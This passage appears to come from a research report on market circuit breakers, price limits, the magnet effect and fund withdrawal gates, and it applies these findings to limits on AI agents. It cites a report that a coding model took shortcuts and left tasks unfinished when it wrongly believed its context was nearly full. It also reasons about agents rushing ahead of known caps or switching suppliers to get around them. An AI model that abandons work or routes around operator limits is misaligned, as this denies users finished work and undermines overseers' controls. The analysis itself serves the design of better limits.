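Kasahara and Yamada's Tokyo evidence on ordinary morning imbalances is better than the Nasdaq evidence, because their comparison group is more convincing and their sample is far larger. But the Nasdaq pauses followed moves closer in size to a crash, and nobody has yet applied a method as good as the Tokyo one to moves that large.

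### Shorter pauses and narrower bands

Differences in the rules might explain some of the disagreement. *Managing Excess Volatility*, by Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, compares two exchanges with different rules. When a price moves too far, both Frankfurt's Xetra system and the Madrid exchange replace ordinary trading with an auction, which lasts a little over two minutes in Frankfurt and a little over five in Madrid. Frankfurt does not publish its price bands, but Clapham and colleagues worked out that most of them were about 3% from the last auction price. Madrid's were between 4% and 10%. The data cover 3,271 interruptions in the largest German and Spanish stocks from 2011 to 2015.

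Volatility was 23% lower in Frankfurt and 20% lower in Madrid in the 15 minutes after an interruption than in the 15 minutes before it. Spreads were 6% wider in Frankfurt and 12% wider in Madrid, and there were fewer orders close to the current price. Clapham and colleagues conclude that interruptions lower volatility but make trading more expensive. However, they did not compare these interruptions with similar price moves that were not interrupted. Volatility normally falls after a sudden spike, so some of the decline would have happened anyway.

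They also conclude that shorter interruptions work better. Within each exchange, the length varied by little more than the random 30 seconds at the end of the auction, and this variation had no significant effect on volatility. The result comes from combining the two exchanges, so it rests largely on the difference between Frankfurt and Madrid, which could have many causes. In the same combined analysis, longer interruptions were followed by a *smaller* loss of nearby orders, although in their discussion they credit the shorter ones with preserving those orders.

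The case for narrow bands is somewhat better, because interruptions with the narrowest bands had the largest drop in volatility at both exchanges. But only 54 of the Frankfurt interruptions were in the narrowest group. Frankfurt also sets each stock's bands according to its past volatility, so calmer stocks tend to have narrower bands. Clapham and colleagues controlled for differences between stocks, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

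Hautsch and Horvath also think US pauses could be shorter, since traders' new orders settled at a price soon after a pause began. None of these studies randomly assigned different pause lengths on the same exchange, which would be the most direct way to find out.

### When many stocks move together

Kasahara and Yamada checked whether pauses worked equally well in all conditions. Their estimates translate into the following reductions in volatility:

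| Condition | Reduction when it does not hold | Reduction when it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The stock fell overnight | 37% | 24% |
| The market's overnight move was among the largest tenth, up or down | 39% | 16% |
| The company had reported earnings or revised its forecast outside trading hours | 31% | 6% |
| The stock was among the most volatile tenth the day before | 33% | 23% |

Pauses were weaker on days when the whole market moved sharply than on ordinary days, and this is the largest well-measured difference. The figure for earnings news is less certain. Kasahara and Yamada describe pauses as weaker in broad market downturns, which goes a little further than their results because their measure of large market moves includes rises. When they separated falling markets from rising ones, pauses seemed to do slightly more for a falling stock if the market was falling too, but that difference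 was not statistically significant. The evidence supports the view that pauses are weaker when a shock hits many stocks at once, but it does not show that they are weaker in a market fall than in an equally large rise.

The European data show a similar pattern. Clapham and colleagues counted how many stocks had an interruption on the same day, and found that volatility fell less when more stocks were interrupted. In Madrid, when ten more stocks were interrupted, most of the average reduction in volatility over the following 15 minutes disappeared. In Frankfurt, the effect was much smaller, and it was not significant over five minutes. This analysis had no comparison group, so the results could also simply mean that markets stay volatile on bad days.

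In Europe, volatility dropped more after interruptions that followed a fall than after those that followed a rise, the opposite of the Japanese result. But in both studies, the calming effect was weaker on days of shared shocks.

Data from Malaysia partly support this. In the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, 81% of shares that hit the lower limit kept falling, compared with 55% of shares that came close to it. In calm periods, the figures were about 60% and 51–55%. But in the 2008 crisis they were 60% and 50%, much as in calm periods. Sifat and Mohamad conclude that limits performed poorly in crises in nearly every respect, especially for falling shares, but their results for volatility after falls are not clearly worse in the two crises than in the four calm periods.

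A shortage of buyers would explain why pauses do less on such days. On the median day in the Tokyo study, about 19 of the 500 stocks (3.8%) paused at the opening, and investors looking for bargains could concentrate on those. On 13 March 2020, the day of the Toyota example, nearly all 500 paused. Those investors had to spread their attention and money over about 26 times as many stocks, when most of the investors were also losing money on shares they already owned.

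News could also be the reason. When a central bank raises interest rates unexpectedly, most companies may actually be worth less, so there is less overreaction for a pause to correct. The figure for earnings news fits this explanation, because the pause appears to do almost nothing even though the shock hits only one company and there are plenty of potential buyers elsewhere. Both explanations are probably partly right, and none of these studies separates them.

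If news justifies most shared moves, a weak pause does little harm, because there was little to prevent. But stopping a panic takes buyers. When a panic is limited to one stock, people who don't own it can buy, but when the alarm reaches the holders of every stock, the likely buyers are busy protecting themselves. In the invented example of 400 agents, if buyers wanted 100 shares a round instead of 900, a two-round pause would collect buy orders for only 200 shares.

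Agents that share models or data may all receive the same alarm about many stocks at the same time. A panic among them would then resemble 13 March 2020 more than a fall in one company's stock.

The studies contain little evidence about the worst cases, partly because of how the researchers chose their samples. In a panic, a stock may pause, reopen, fall and pause again. Hautsch and Horvath left out any pause within two hours of another. When measuring volatility, Kasahara and Yamada left out stocks that paused again within half an hour. Clapham and colleagues removed 341 interruptions, about 8% of the total, because they were too close together, and acknowledge that this may have biased their results. These exclusions made the measurements cleaner but removed many of the cases where the first pause had failed to stop the fall.

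## Why a known limit can bring the rush forward

Traders who expect a pause may rush to trade before it starts, as the early rise in volatility before Nasdaq's pauses suggested. Economists call it the magnet effect when traders' fear of being locked out makes a price move faster towards a limit. When this effect is strong, a limit meant to stop a fall helps to cause it.

### Selling early into a thin market

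*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) models traders who have no special information but need to trade, for example to raise cash. As Jian, Zhu and colleagues summarise the model in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, these traders split their orders between two periods when there is no circuit breaker. When the price gets close to a halt, they can no longer count on being able to trade in the second period, so they move those orders into the first. Fewer buyers are available then, and the price moves further than it would have otherwise.

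The invented market of 400 agents shows how this can go wrong. Buyers will take 900 shares a round, and each share sold beyond that lowers the price by 0.001 percentage points. Suppose the price is already down 5%, trading will halt at 7%, and each agent has 8 shares to sell over the next four rounds. If every agent sells 2 shares a round, the buyers can take all 800 and the price stops falling. But if every agent tries to sell all 8 at once, there are 3,200 shares for sale and buyers for only 900. The surplus of 2,300 would lower the price by another 2.3 points, past the 7% limit, so trading halts with about 300 shares unsold.

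The agents in this example changed only the timing of their sales. None of them received bad news or decided to sell more. Rushing was also reasonable, because an agent that kept to its original schedule while the others rushed would have been stuck with most of its shares.

In a 2001 laboratory experiment that Subrahmanyam describes in his review for the UK government, traders sped up their trading as the price approached the trigger for a market-wide halt. He also says that the risk of setting off a halt can discourage large orders. A trader with private information may want to place one large order before the information spreads, but in a model he published in 1997, such traders make their orders smaller to avoid triggering the halt. That would weaken the rush, but small investors would face a wider gap between buying and selling prices.

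### Two investors who disagree

In the published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen and colleagues derive the magnet effect differently, using a model in which nobody has to raise cash. Two investors trade a stock that stands for the whole market. They disagree about how fast its value will grow, so the optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy more stock. This is fairly safe while the market is open, because the optimist can sell a little whenever the price drops.

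The price lies between the two investors' valuations, closer to the richer investor's. If the optimist, who owns 90% of the wealth, thinks the stock is worth $100 and the pessimist thinks it is worth $98, the price is about $99.80.

Now add a rule that closes the market for the rest of the day once the price has fallen 5%. The effects follow in four steps:

1. After the closure, neither investor can trade. An optimist who still owed money could lose everything without being able to sell, so the optimist must have no debt when the market closes.
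2. To repay the debt, the optimist has to sell shares, and only the pessimist can buy them. The price therefore has to fall to the pessimist's valuation, even though the pessimist has only a tenth of the wealth.
3. Both investors can foresee this. As the price nears the threshold, the optimist starts to cut back on borrowing, and the pessimist's valuation counts for more and more.
4. Bad news now lowers the price twice, because the stock is worth less and the closure is closer.

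In the 2017 draft by Chen and colleagues, the stock's underlying value has a daily volatility of 3%. Without a circuit breaker, the volatility of the price peaks at about 3.2%. With one, it reaches 6% at the threshold if a quarter of the day has passed, so news that changes the underlying value by 1% moves the price by about 2%. If three-quarters of the day has passed, the peak is only 4.5%, because investors would be locked in for less time.

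In a version of the draft's model where one investor's mood follows recent news, circuit breakers make daily price ranges of more than 6% rarer, but they make ranges of 4.5% to 6% and days of very high volatility more common. A regulator who counts only the days with the largest ranges would see an improvement and miss the rise in volatility within the day. According to the published article, circuit breakers may leave investors as a whole better or worse off. They do harm when investors trade mainly to share risk, but can help when investors trade mainly on mistaken beliefs.

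The result depends heavily on borrowing. If the optimist is rich enough to own the whole stock market without debt, and there are enough safe bonds for the pessimist to hold, the optimist sets the price at the closure. A circuit breaker can then raise the price and lower volatility. The draft argues that there are probably too few safe bonds for this to happen in practice. In the model, the closure lasts until the end of the day, so the effect should be weaker for a pause of a few minutes.

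The model implies that price records from before a limit existed will understate how often the price will hit it, because nobody was rushing to trade before the price reached it. A limit that looks wide enough in those records may turn out to be too tight.

### China's four days

China's market-wide circuit breaker took effect on 1 January 2016 and lasted four trading days. The regulator hoped to prevent more extreme swings after the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, dropped 45% between June and August 2015. A 5% rise or fall in the index from the previous day's close stopped all trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

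| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index is down 5%; trading stops | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index is down 7%; market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 or 9:59 a.m. |

On the first day, turnover peaked in the final minute before the market closed, according to Astro Awani's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets*. On 7 January the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. In a statement quoted in SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, it blamed a "magnet effect" that drew investors to sell as the index approached the thresholds. But it also said the rule was not the main reason for the slump.

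That seems fair, because investors had other reasons to sell. SHINE mentions a sharp devaluation of the yuan, weak manufacturing figures and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by major shareholders. Jian and colleagues write that there was no major economic news during the four days, which is hard to reconcile with these reports. The index might have fallen 7% on both days even without a circuit breaker.

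The rule is a more convincing explanation for the speed of the fall after each pause. On 7 January the index took 12 minutes to fall the first 5% and one or two minutes to fall the next 2%. When trading resumed, every investor knew that a further drop of two points would lock them in until the next day. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reported complaints from analysts and investors that the thresholds were too low and too close together. The first two US thresholds are six points apart, so prices there can fall much further after the first halt before trading stops again. However, sell orders that built up during the 15-minute pause could also have caused a sudden drop, even if nobody feared the second threshold.

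Something similar had happened in New York on 27 October 1997. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down 350 points, or 4.54%, which triggered a half-hour trading halt. Within 24 minutes of the restart, the index had fallen another 200 points and reached the second threshold, which closed the market early. Prices steadied the next day, and the US later adopted considerably wider thresholds.

Jian and colleagues tested the Chinese episode with minute-by-minute prices of index futures. They looked for jumps, which are sudden moves too large to be ordinary volatility. They found 13 jumps in 2,700 minutes over the ten trading days before the rule, and 10 in 624 minutes while it was in force. Jumps were more than three times as frequent under the rule and, on average, more than twice as large.

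As the index fell towards the 5% threshold, price jumps became more likely, but ordinary volatility and the chance of a further price fall hardly changed. Traders wanted to trade more, while the number of orders available to trade against stayed about the same. The distance to the threshold made no difference in a comparison period when the index moved far enough to have triggered a halt but there were no circuit breakers.

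This is limited evidence for a magnet effect, since it rests on ten jumps and two approaches to the threshold. Jian and colleagues also excluded everything after the first halt on each day, which was reasonable because a halt changes the market. Their result therefore doesn't cover the minutes after trading resumed, which made the episode famous.

Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, also found a magnet effect in the index and individual stocks. Chinese shares have their own daily limits, and some stocks rose to their upper limits while the market was collapsing. By one measure, the pull of those upper limits became six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold. Buyers, too, may have been rushing to trade before the closure. The finding rests on a small number of stocks, but it suggests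 that two limits that look harmless separately can strengthen each other.

### Evidence from other markets

Like studies of pauses, studies of the magnet effect have trouble with comparison groups. Few of them can separate the effect of the limit from the effects of the fall that brought the price near it.

Stocks in Taiwan have daily price limits. A 2009 study by Hsieh, Kim and Yang found that the closer a price was to its limit, the more likely the next trade was to move it closer still. Chen, Gao and colleagues note in *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* (2017) that this pattern is weaker for the lower limit than for the upper one. That weakens the case that panic among sellers is the main cause.

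In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey describes how Chen and colleagues tested their model on US data, using S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to the nearest circuit-breaker threshold, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility also rose faster near the threshold, which is more telling because some increase is normal in any falling market.

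Kim's master's thesis, *The Ex-ante Effects of Circuit Breakers* (2026), used a similar method on Korean index futures from 2015 to 2025. Korea halts its stock markets for 20 minutes when an index has been down 8% for one minute, then reopens them with a ten-minute auction. Near the threshold, further falls became more likely in both the main market and KOSDAQ, a less liquid market. In KOSDAQ, sudden jumps also became more likely, and volatility rose steeply within the last percentage point before the threshold. In the main market, jumps became more likely only under a looser definition of a jump.

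The best evidence against a magnet effect comes from Europe. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) studied 3,271 interruptions, the same number as in the Frankfurt and Madrid comparison. Trading and volatility gradually decreased as prices approached the threshold, and falling prices began to recover. The result was the same where the exchange published its price bands, so Frankfurt's secret bands cannot explain it. It also did not depend on the amount of high-speed trading.

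*The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines nine trading halts in six countries in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Prices moved faster before the halts and traders behaved more alike, as the magnet effect predicts. Yet in most cases trading volume fell and the market became more stable, which does not suggest a rush to sell. Chen, quoted by Vereckey, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" in the US data for that month, and thinks the US market would probably have been fine without its four halts.

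| Limit | How long traders are locked out | What happens close to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limits on Taiwanese stocks | Up to the rest of the day | Prices tend to keep moving towards the limit, especially when rising |
| Chinese market, January 2016 | 15 minutes, then the rest of the day | Jumps become more likely, but ordinary volatility does not change |
| US market, 2013–2020 | 15 minutes at the first two thresholds | Volatility and trading volume rise |
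| Korean markets, 2015–2025 | 20 minutes, then a ten-minute auction | Volatility rises and further falls become more likely |
| Nine market-wide halts, March 2020 | Varies by country | Prices speed up, but volume mostly falls |
| Single stocks in Frankfurt and Madrid | About two and five minutes | Trading and volatility slow down |

Kim counts 21 of the 33 studies in Sifat and Mohamad's survey as supporting the magnet effect. This count can't settle much because, as Sifat and Mohamad point out, many early studies used daily prices, which cannot show what traders did in the last few minutes before a price hit its limit, and the rules differ between exchanges.

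The length of the lock-out may explain part of the disagreement. A trader who misses the last chance to sell in Frankfurt waits about two minutes, while a trader in China in 2016 had to wait until the next day. The model by Chen and colleagues also predicts a stronger effect when investors would be locked in for longer. But the European study covers single stocks and most of the others cover whole markets, so length is not the only difference. The magnet effect probably occurs before long closures that everyone can see coming, but there is little sign of it before short pauses in single stocks.

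### Traders who use the limit

Investors may also push a price towards its limit for reasons other than fear. Chen, Gao and colleagues obtained trading records from the Shenzhen exchange, where most stocks may rise or fall by at most 10% a day, and sorted individual investors by account size. On days when a stock hit its upper limit, investors with more than 10 million yuan in shares bought, as a group, 0.69% of the shares available for trading. The next day they sold 0.51%. As a group, investors with less than 5 million yuan sold on the first day and bought on the second.

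The large investors made money because the price usually opened higher the morning after a limit day. Presumably, some buyers who could not get shares at the limit were still waiting. In the long run, the price fell back. No such jump followed days when a stock rose by just under 10%, so the limit itself seems to have created the opportunity.

A change in the limit supports this reading. When a company does badly for long enough, the exchange gives it a special status and cuts its daily limit from 10% to 5%. Among 119 such stocks, daily rises of more than 4% became more common after the cut. The large investors began buying at 5% and selling the next day only after the limit changed.

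Large investors sold on the day a stock hit the lower limit and sold a little more the next day, unlike their trading at the upper limit. Chen, Gao and colleagues attribute this difference to the difficulty of short selling, or selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Where short selling is easy, a known lower limit might attract the same kind of trader as the upper limit.

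### Halts that are harder to foresee

If traders rush because they can see how far the price is from a threshold, one remedy is to base the halt on something other than price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) models a market in which investors' estimates of the chance of a halt feed back into the price. In the model, a halt at a set price made the market more volatile beforehand and pulled the price towards that level. A halt at a set level of volatility reduced these side effects.

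Basing halts on volatility makes sense for a slow decline. A market that drifts down 6% over a day would be one percentage point from a 7% price threshold but might be far from a volatility threshold, so traders would not need to hurry. The advantage is less clear in a fast fall, because a rush of selling raises volatility and so brings the halt closer. Traders could learn to watch volatility as they now watch the price. The proposal comes from a model, and the US and Chinese market-wide rules both used price.

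In Vereckey's article, Chen similarly advises regulators not to rely on price alone and to look for direct signs that trading has become disorderly. He also recommends wider thresholds in markets where large moves are normal, and by that standard China's 5% threshold was too tight.

### Withdrawal gates at money-market funds

The same problem has appeared in money-market funds, where there was no share price to watch. These funds hold short-term debt and let investors withdraw their cash daily, so many companies use them much like bank accounts. Under rules that the SEC adopted in 2014, a fund that held corporate debt could charge a withdrawal fee or stop withdrawals for up to ten business days, which is known as a gate. Either step was allowed once the fund's weekly liquid assets, roughly what it could turn into cash within a week, fell below 30% of the total. Supporters hoped that the gate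 would stop a run. But the funds had to publish the percentage every business day, so investors could see when it was getting close to 30%.

In March 2020, investors withdrew large sums from these funds. Li, Li, Macchiavelli and Zhou (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, found that withdrawals sped up as a fund's liquid assets approached 30%. No fund actually closed its gate or charged the fee, so the possibility alone appears to have sped up withdrawals. Some of the difference between funds may also have arisen because investors worry about a fund that is running short of cash, even without a gate.

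In 2023 the SEC removed the gates and the link between liquid assets and fees. It required certain funds for institutional investors to charge a fee on days when net withdrawals exceed 5% of the fund's assets, unless the cost of meeting those withdrawals is negligible. This threshold is harder to anticipate because it depends on what other investors do that day. Investors who pay the fee can also still withdraw their money, which a gate would have prevented.

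### When AI agents would rush

These cases suggest that an AI agent would rush towards a limit only under three conditions.

**The agent knows the limit.** It must know roughly where the limit is and how close it has come to reaching it. US exchanges publish their price bands continuously, so any trading agent can read them. An operator can hide a limit it sets on a single agent, although the agent might work it out from rejected orders.

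A known limit gives an agent reason to rush only if the agent expects to be locked out and would lose something by being stopped. An agent that has to cover a loss before the end of the day has much more reason to hurry than one with no deadline and no debt, which loses little in a five-minute pause. A rate limit that renews the allowance every minute gives little reason to rush, because the agent can act again after a short wait.

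**The agent can act earlier.** It needs something to bring forward, such as a sale planned for later. Limits on individual agents can help. In the example above, a limit of 2 shares per agent per round would have kept all 400 agents to their original schedule, and the market would have stayed open. Even a limit of 7 shares would have stopped the fall at 6.9%, just short of the halt, and the buyers could have taken the remaining shares in the next round.

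Other limits on agents could also create a rush. Suppose 20 agents share a budget of 1,000 purchases a day and can all see how much is left. Each has a reason to buy early, before the others use up the budget. Separate budgets of 50 purchases each would remove that reason. A loss limit can have a similar effect. An agent that knows its operator will freeze it at a loss of $100,000 may sell at a loss of $90,000, while it still can.

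There is very little evidence on whether agents built on language models behave like this. The closest report is *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Cognition found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was near the end of this window, even when it had plenty of room left. The model consistently underestimated how much room remained.

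To remedy this, Cognition gave the model a window of one million tokens (the word fragments that models process) but let it use only 200,000. This hid the real limit, in effect removing the first condition, and the model then behaved as if it had plenty of room.

This was an engineering team's account of one model, without counts or a controlled comparison, and Anthropic has released newer models since. The agent was also running out of room for its own work, not competing with other agents to get out first. The AI traders in a 2026 market simulation do not foresee halts, so that study doesn't show whether a known limit makes agents sell earlier either. A direct test would put many agents in a market with a halt, tell only some of them where the threshold is, and compare how early each group sells.

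## Where the pressure goes when one part is stopped

When an exchange pauses trading in one share, its owners may still need cash or want less risk. Suppose a fund owns shares in two banks, A and B, and has to raise $10 million by noon. If trading in A stops, the fund can sell more of B. Other owners of A may also sell B as a hedge, because the two banks' shares tend to fall together. B's price then drops even though nobody has learned anything new about B.

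But the pause could also protect B. Traders who quote prices for B use A's price as a guide. If a faulty algorithm is pushing A down, they mistakenly lower their quotes for B too. Pausing A removes this misleading price. It may also spare investors who borrowed money from demands for cash that would force them to sell B.

Brugler, Linton and colleagues describe both effects in a 2018 Bank of England working paper, *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, and say it is unclear in advance which is stronger.

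### The same share on two exchanges

The easiest way around a halt would be to trade the same share elsewhere. In his 1994 paper, Subrahmanyam models a main market and a smaller "satellite" market, with a circuit breaker that halts both. Traders switch from the main market to the satellite, and volatility and liquidity fall on the main market and rise on the satellite. A regulator who watched only the main market might credit the circuit breaker with calming prices, when some of the volatility had moved to the satellite.

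Because the halt closes both markets, the traders must be moving before it happens, so closing every market at the same moment is not enough to prevent the shift. In his 2012 review, Subrahmanyam links the problem to triggers that depend on one market's price. If price-triggered halts are necessary, he recommends coordinating them and basing them on percentage moves on more than one exchange. He cites Moser's finding that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) rose substantially in October 1989, when index futures reached uncoordinated price limits.

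European data on single shares contradict the theory. *Coordination of circuit breakers* examined 2,337 interruptions on the German exchange Deutsche Boerse. Trading in the same shares on other venues fell during the interruptions, and volatility showed no sign of spreading there. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) found much the same in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, a study for the EU's markets regulator with 8,896 halts in its sample. The smaller venues stayed open, but trading there dropped so sharply that they call it a "hidden" circuit breaker. Investors were waiting for the main exchange's auction to set a price.

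The halts in these studies were usually short, and the smaller venues had no good price of their own. Traders have less reason to wait if they can trade a different share that has its own price. In the US, an LULD pause covers all venues, so traders can't move to another one.

### Other shares in London

The best evidence on how halting one share affects others comes from two studies of the London Stock Exchange, both covering July and August 2011. The exchange halted a share if its next trade would be too far, usually 10%, from the price at the last auction. The halt lasted about five minutes and ended with an auction, while all other shares kept trading.

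Brugler and colleagues compared 169 halts with 135 near-halts, in which a share came within one percentage point of its limit but did not cross it in the next 15 minutes. They matched each halt to the five near-halts closest in date and time of day. They then measured how the rest of the 615 shares traded over those 15 minutes.

Looking at the other shares avoids a flaw in earlier near-miss studies. Brugler and colleagues demonstrate the flaw with an imaginary limit at 7%, where trading in fact continued. Shares that crossed this line were more volatile afterwards than shares that almost reached it, and their prices more often kept moving in the same direction. In a near-miss study, both results would have looked like effects of a limit that did not exist. This casts some doubt on Kim and Rhee's findings from Tokyo, including the one on price discovery.

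After a real halt in London, volatility in the other shares was about 7% lower than after a near-halt, and their bid-ask spreads were about 1% narrower. Trading volume did not change significantly, so the halts did not produce a visible rush into other shares.

The paper describes the drop in volatility as half a standard deviation, but that figure divides a change in the logarithm of volatility by the standard deviation of volatility itself. With both in logarithms, the drop is about a seventh of a standard deviation, and it is only just statistically significant. The other shares were already about 3% less volatile in the 15 minutes *before* a halt than before a near-halt. That difference could be chance, but it could also account for part of the result.

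The earlier study, by Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, covers only the 100 largest companies but separates falls from rises:

| Suspended share | Other shares in the same industry | Shares in other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Hit its lower limit | Traded in a more orderly way | No significant effect |
| Hit its upper limit | Traded more often, with noisier prices | Traded more often, with noisier prices |

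Suspensions therefore seemed to limit the spread of disorder when prices were falling, but to add to it when prices were rising. Brugler and Linton suggest that borrowed money could explain the difference. Volatility usually rises when prices fall, which leads lenders to ask traders for more cash. That makes trading harder and prices even more volatile. Suspending the most volatile stock may interrupt that loop. Brugler and Linton did not test this explanation. The 2018 paper does not report falls and rises separately, so the contrast rests on one study covering two months.

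Longer suspensions did not improve trading in the suspended share itself. London ended each auction at a random moment within a 30-second window, so some suspensions were slightly longer than others by chance. Longer auctions were followed by worse trading in the suspended share after price falls, but length made no detectable difference after rises. A pause could therefore help other shares while harming the suspended one.

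US evidence points the other way. Cui and Gozluklu (2016), in *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, studied the first US single-stock pauses and found that large price moves and heavy trading spread to shares that had not paused. They attribute this to arbitrageurs, traders who bet on the relationship between two prices. An arbitrageur who has bought shares in one oil company and sold short shares in another may have to adjust the second position if trading in the first is paused. Brugler and colleagues note that the data included only 54 such pauses. They also warn that their own result might not hold when the whole market is under stress, such as on 24 August 2015.

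### 24 August 2015

That Monday, US share prices were falling before the market opened. S&P 500 futures reached their 5% limit, and trading in them stopped from 9:25 a.m. until the stock exchanges opened at 9:30, so traders lost one of their best guides to where shares would open.

Many shares then opened late. The NYSE opened some stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks, according to the SEC staff's research note, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces. The rest could still trade on other exchanges, but without an opening price from the NYSE.

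This mattered for exchange-traded funds that hold a basket of shares. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because professional traders buy the fund when it is too cheap and sell the shares it holds. They can do this safely only if they know what those shares are worth. Mary Jo White, who chaired the SEC, made this point in a speech quoted in Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks*. She added that without this knowledge, a fund's price can move far from the value of its holdings.

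In the opening minutes, the number of fund shares that traders were offering to buy or sell near the current price was more than 90% below normal, while trading volume was several times higher than usual. Dozens of share funds fell far below the indices they were supposed to track, as a former SEC commissioner recalled in National Law Review's *SEC Calls for Enhanced Scrutiny of Exchange-traded Funds (ETFs)*. Of the 1,278 LULD pauses that day, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products and only 220 were in everything else, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

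The late openings also distorted the trigger for the market-wide halt, which requires a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index. The published index used Friday's closing prices for any NYSE share that had not yet opened there. Four measures of the same 500 companies therefore gave different answers:

| Measure | Largest fall from Friday's close |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 index, as published | 5.2% |
| S&P 500 futures | 7% |
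| SPY, the most heavily traded S&P 500 fund | 7.8% |
| SPY's holdings, at their latest trade prices on any venue | 8% |

The market-wide halt never took effect. That may have done no harm, since SPY was back above its opening price by 9:40, but the rule relied on a number calculated partly from three-day-old data.

It is harder to show that the stopped markets caused the trouble in the funds. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) found that 302 of 1,569 funds paused. The quarter of funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times more likely to pause than the quarter that moved least closely with it. Pauses were also more common where trading volume had jumped and where orders had disappeared. This is consistent with people selling broad funds to get out of the whole US market while the usual buyers stepped back. But the data do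 not identify the sellers, who might have chosen those funds even if every share had opened on time.

Two comparisons suggest that late openings explain only part of the volatility. QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index, was also extremely volatile, although all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on schedule. Three funds that track the S&P 500 also traded very differently from one another that morning, according to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). SPY and VOO stayed fairly close to the futures price, but IVV, which has essentially the same holdings, paused twice, and between the pauses its bid-ask spread reached more than 250 times its usual size.

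The pauses did affect linked markets, since trading in a fund's options stopped when the fund paused. Even outside the pauses, options on those funds went longer without firm quotes than options on other funds, possibly because the paused funds were already in worse trouble.

Among the 90 funds with listed options in which trading paused, 50 had more than four pauses and one had 11. The rules then allowed other exchanges to restart trading after ten minutes if the listing exchange had not reopened the security. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) removed that option. A pause now lasts until the listing exchange reopens the security, unless a technical failure prevents it, and no venue may resume trading without price bands. According to the SEC, an earlier amendment, in force from July 2016, followed an analysis showing that most of the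 halts were in securities without a trade in the opening auction.

The exchanges expected the 2017 change to reduce repeat pauses. A possible drawback is that a longer pause in one share also leaves the funds that hold it without a reliable price for longer.

London and New York may have had different results because of how much other traders needed the stopped prices. In London, usually only one share was behaving oddly, and the rest of the market could do without its price. In New York, prices were missing for the futures and a large proportion of the biggest companies, and everyone else depended on them. No study has tested this explanation directly.

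### When an agent turns to another supplier

The studies above measured traders, so extending their findings to other agents is inference. But the basic mechanism requires only an agent with a goal and more than one way to reach it. An agent that has used up its allowance for one asset, tool or service can try another.

Suppose three retailers each have an agent that rents cloud servers, and a surge in online orders leads each agent to want 100 more. Supplier A has 250 spare servers and supplier B has 200. The retailers are considering different limits on new servers per hour:

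| Limit on each agent | Servers requested from A | Servers requested from B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 50, after A runs out | Every retailer gets its servers, but A has none left for other customers |
| 30 from A | 90 | 210 | B runs out while 160 servers at A stand idle |
| 30 from each supplier | 90 | 90 | Neither runs out; the retailers get 120 fewer servers than they wanted |
| 30 in total | 90 | 0 | Neither runs out; the retailers get 210 fewer servers than they wanted |

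B runs out only when the limit applies to A alone. Anyone who checked only A's figures would call that limit a success, much like the regulator who watches only the main market in Subrahmanyam's model. The shortage at B could then grow if its regular customers use agents that reserve extra servers whenever supplies look short. Separate limits at A and B work until somebody adds a supplier C. Only a limit on the total closes off every alternative, but it also blocks purchases that the retailers may need.

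Displacement is probably more likely here than between European exchanges, where traders waited because they needed the main exchange's price. A server from B works just as well whether or not A is available, so the agent has no reason to wait.

The wording of a refusal might matter too. If A's system replies only that the request failed, an agent may conclude that servers are scarce and order more elsewhere. A reply that the agent has reached its own limit does not indicate a shortage.

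Limits that share a trigger, so that reaching a threshold in one place restricts the agent everywhere, would reduce this displacement, but they have their own risks. Guillaumie and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Liu and Zeng in which circuit breakers made otherwise independent stocks crash together in times of stress. Similarly, a shared trigger could cut an agent off from B because of a problem only at A.

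A shared trigger also needs current data from every part it covers. If A's usage records stop updating during an outage, the total will be too low and the limit will let the agent keep buying servers. The S&P 500 index similarly understated the fall while it still contained Friday's prices.

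## Why small limits on many similar agents do not limit the total

A limit on each agent holds down the total only while there are few agents. With three retailers, a limit of 30 new servers an hour each kept both cloud suppliers from running out. Thirty retailers could request 900 servers an hour, twice as many as the two suppliers have, without any of them breaking the same limit.

### From 400 agents to 800

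In the invented share market, each agent sells 3 shares for every percentage point the price falls. A cap of 13 shares per round was just small enough to stop the selling by 400 agents.

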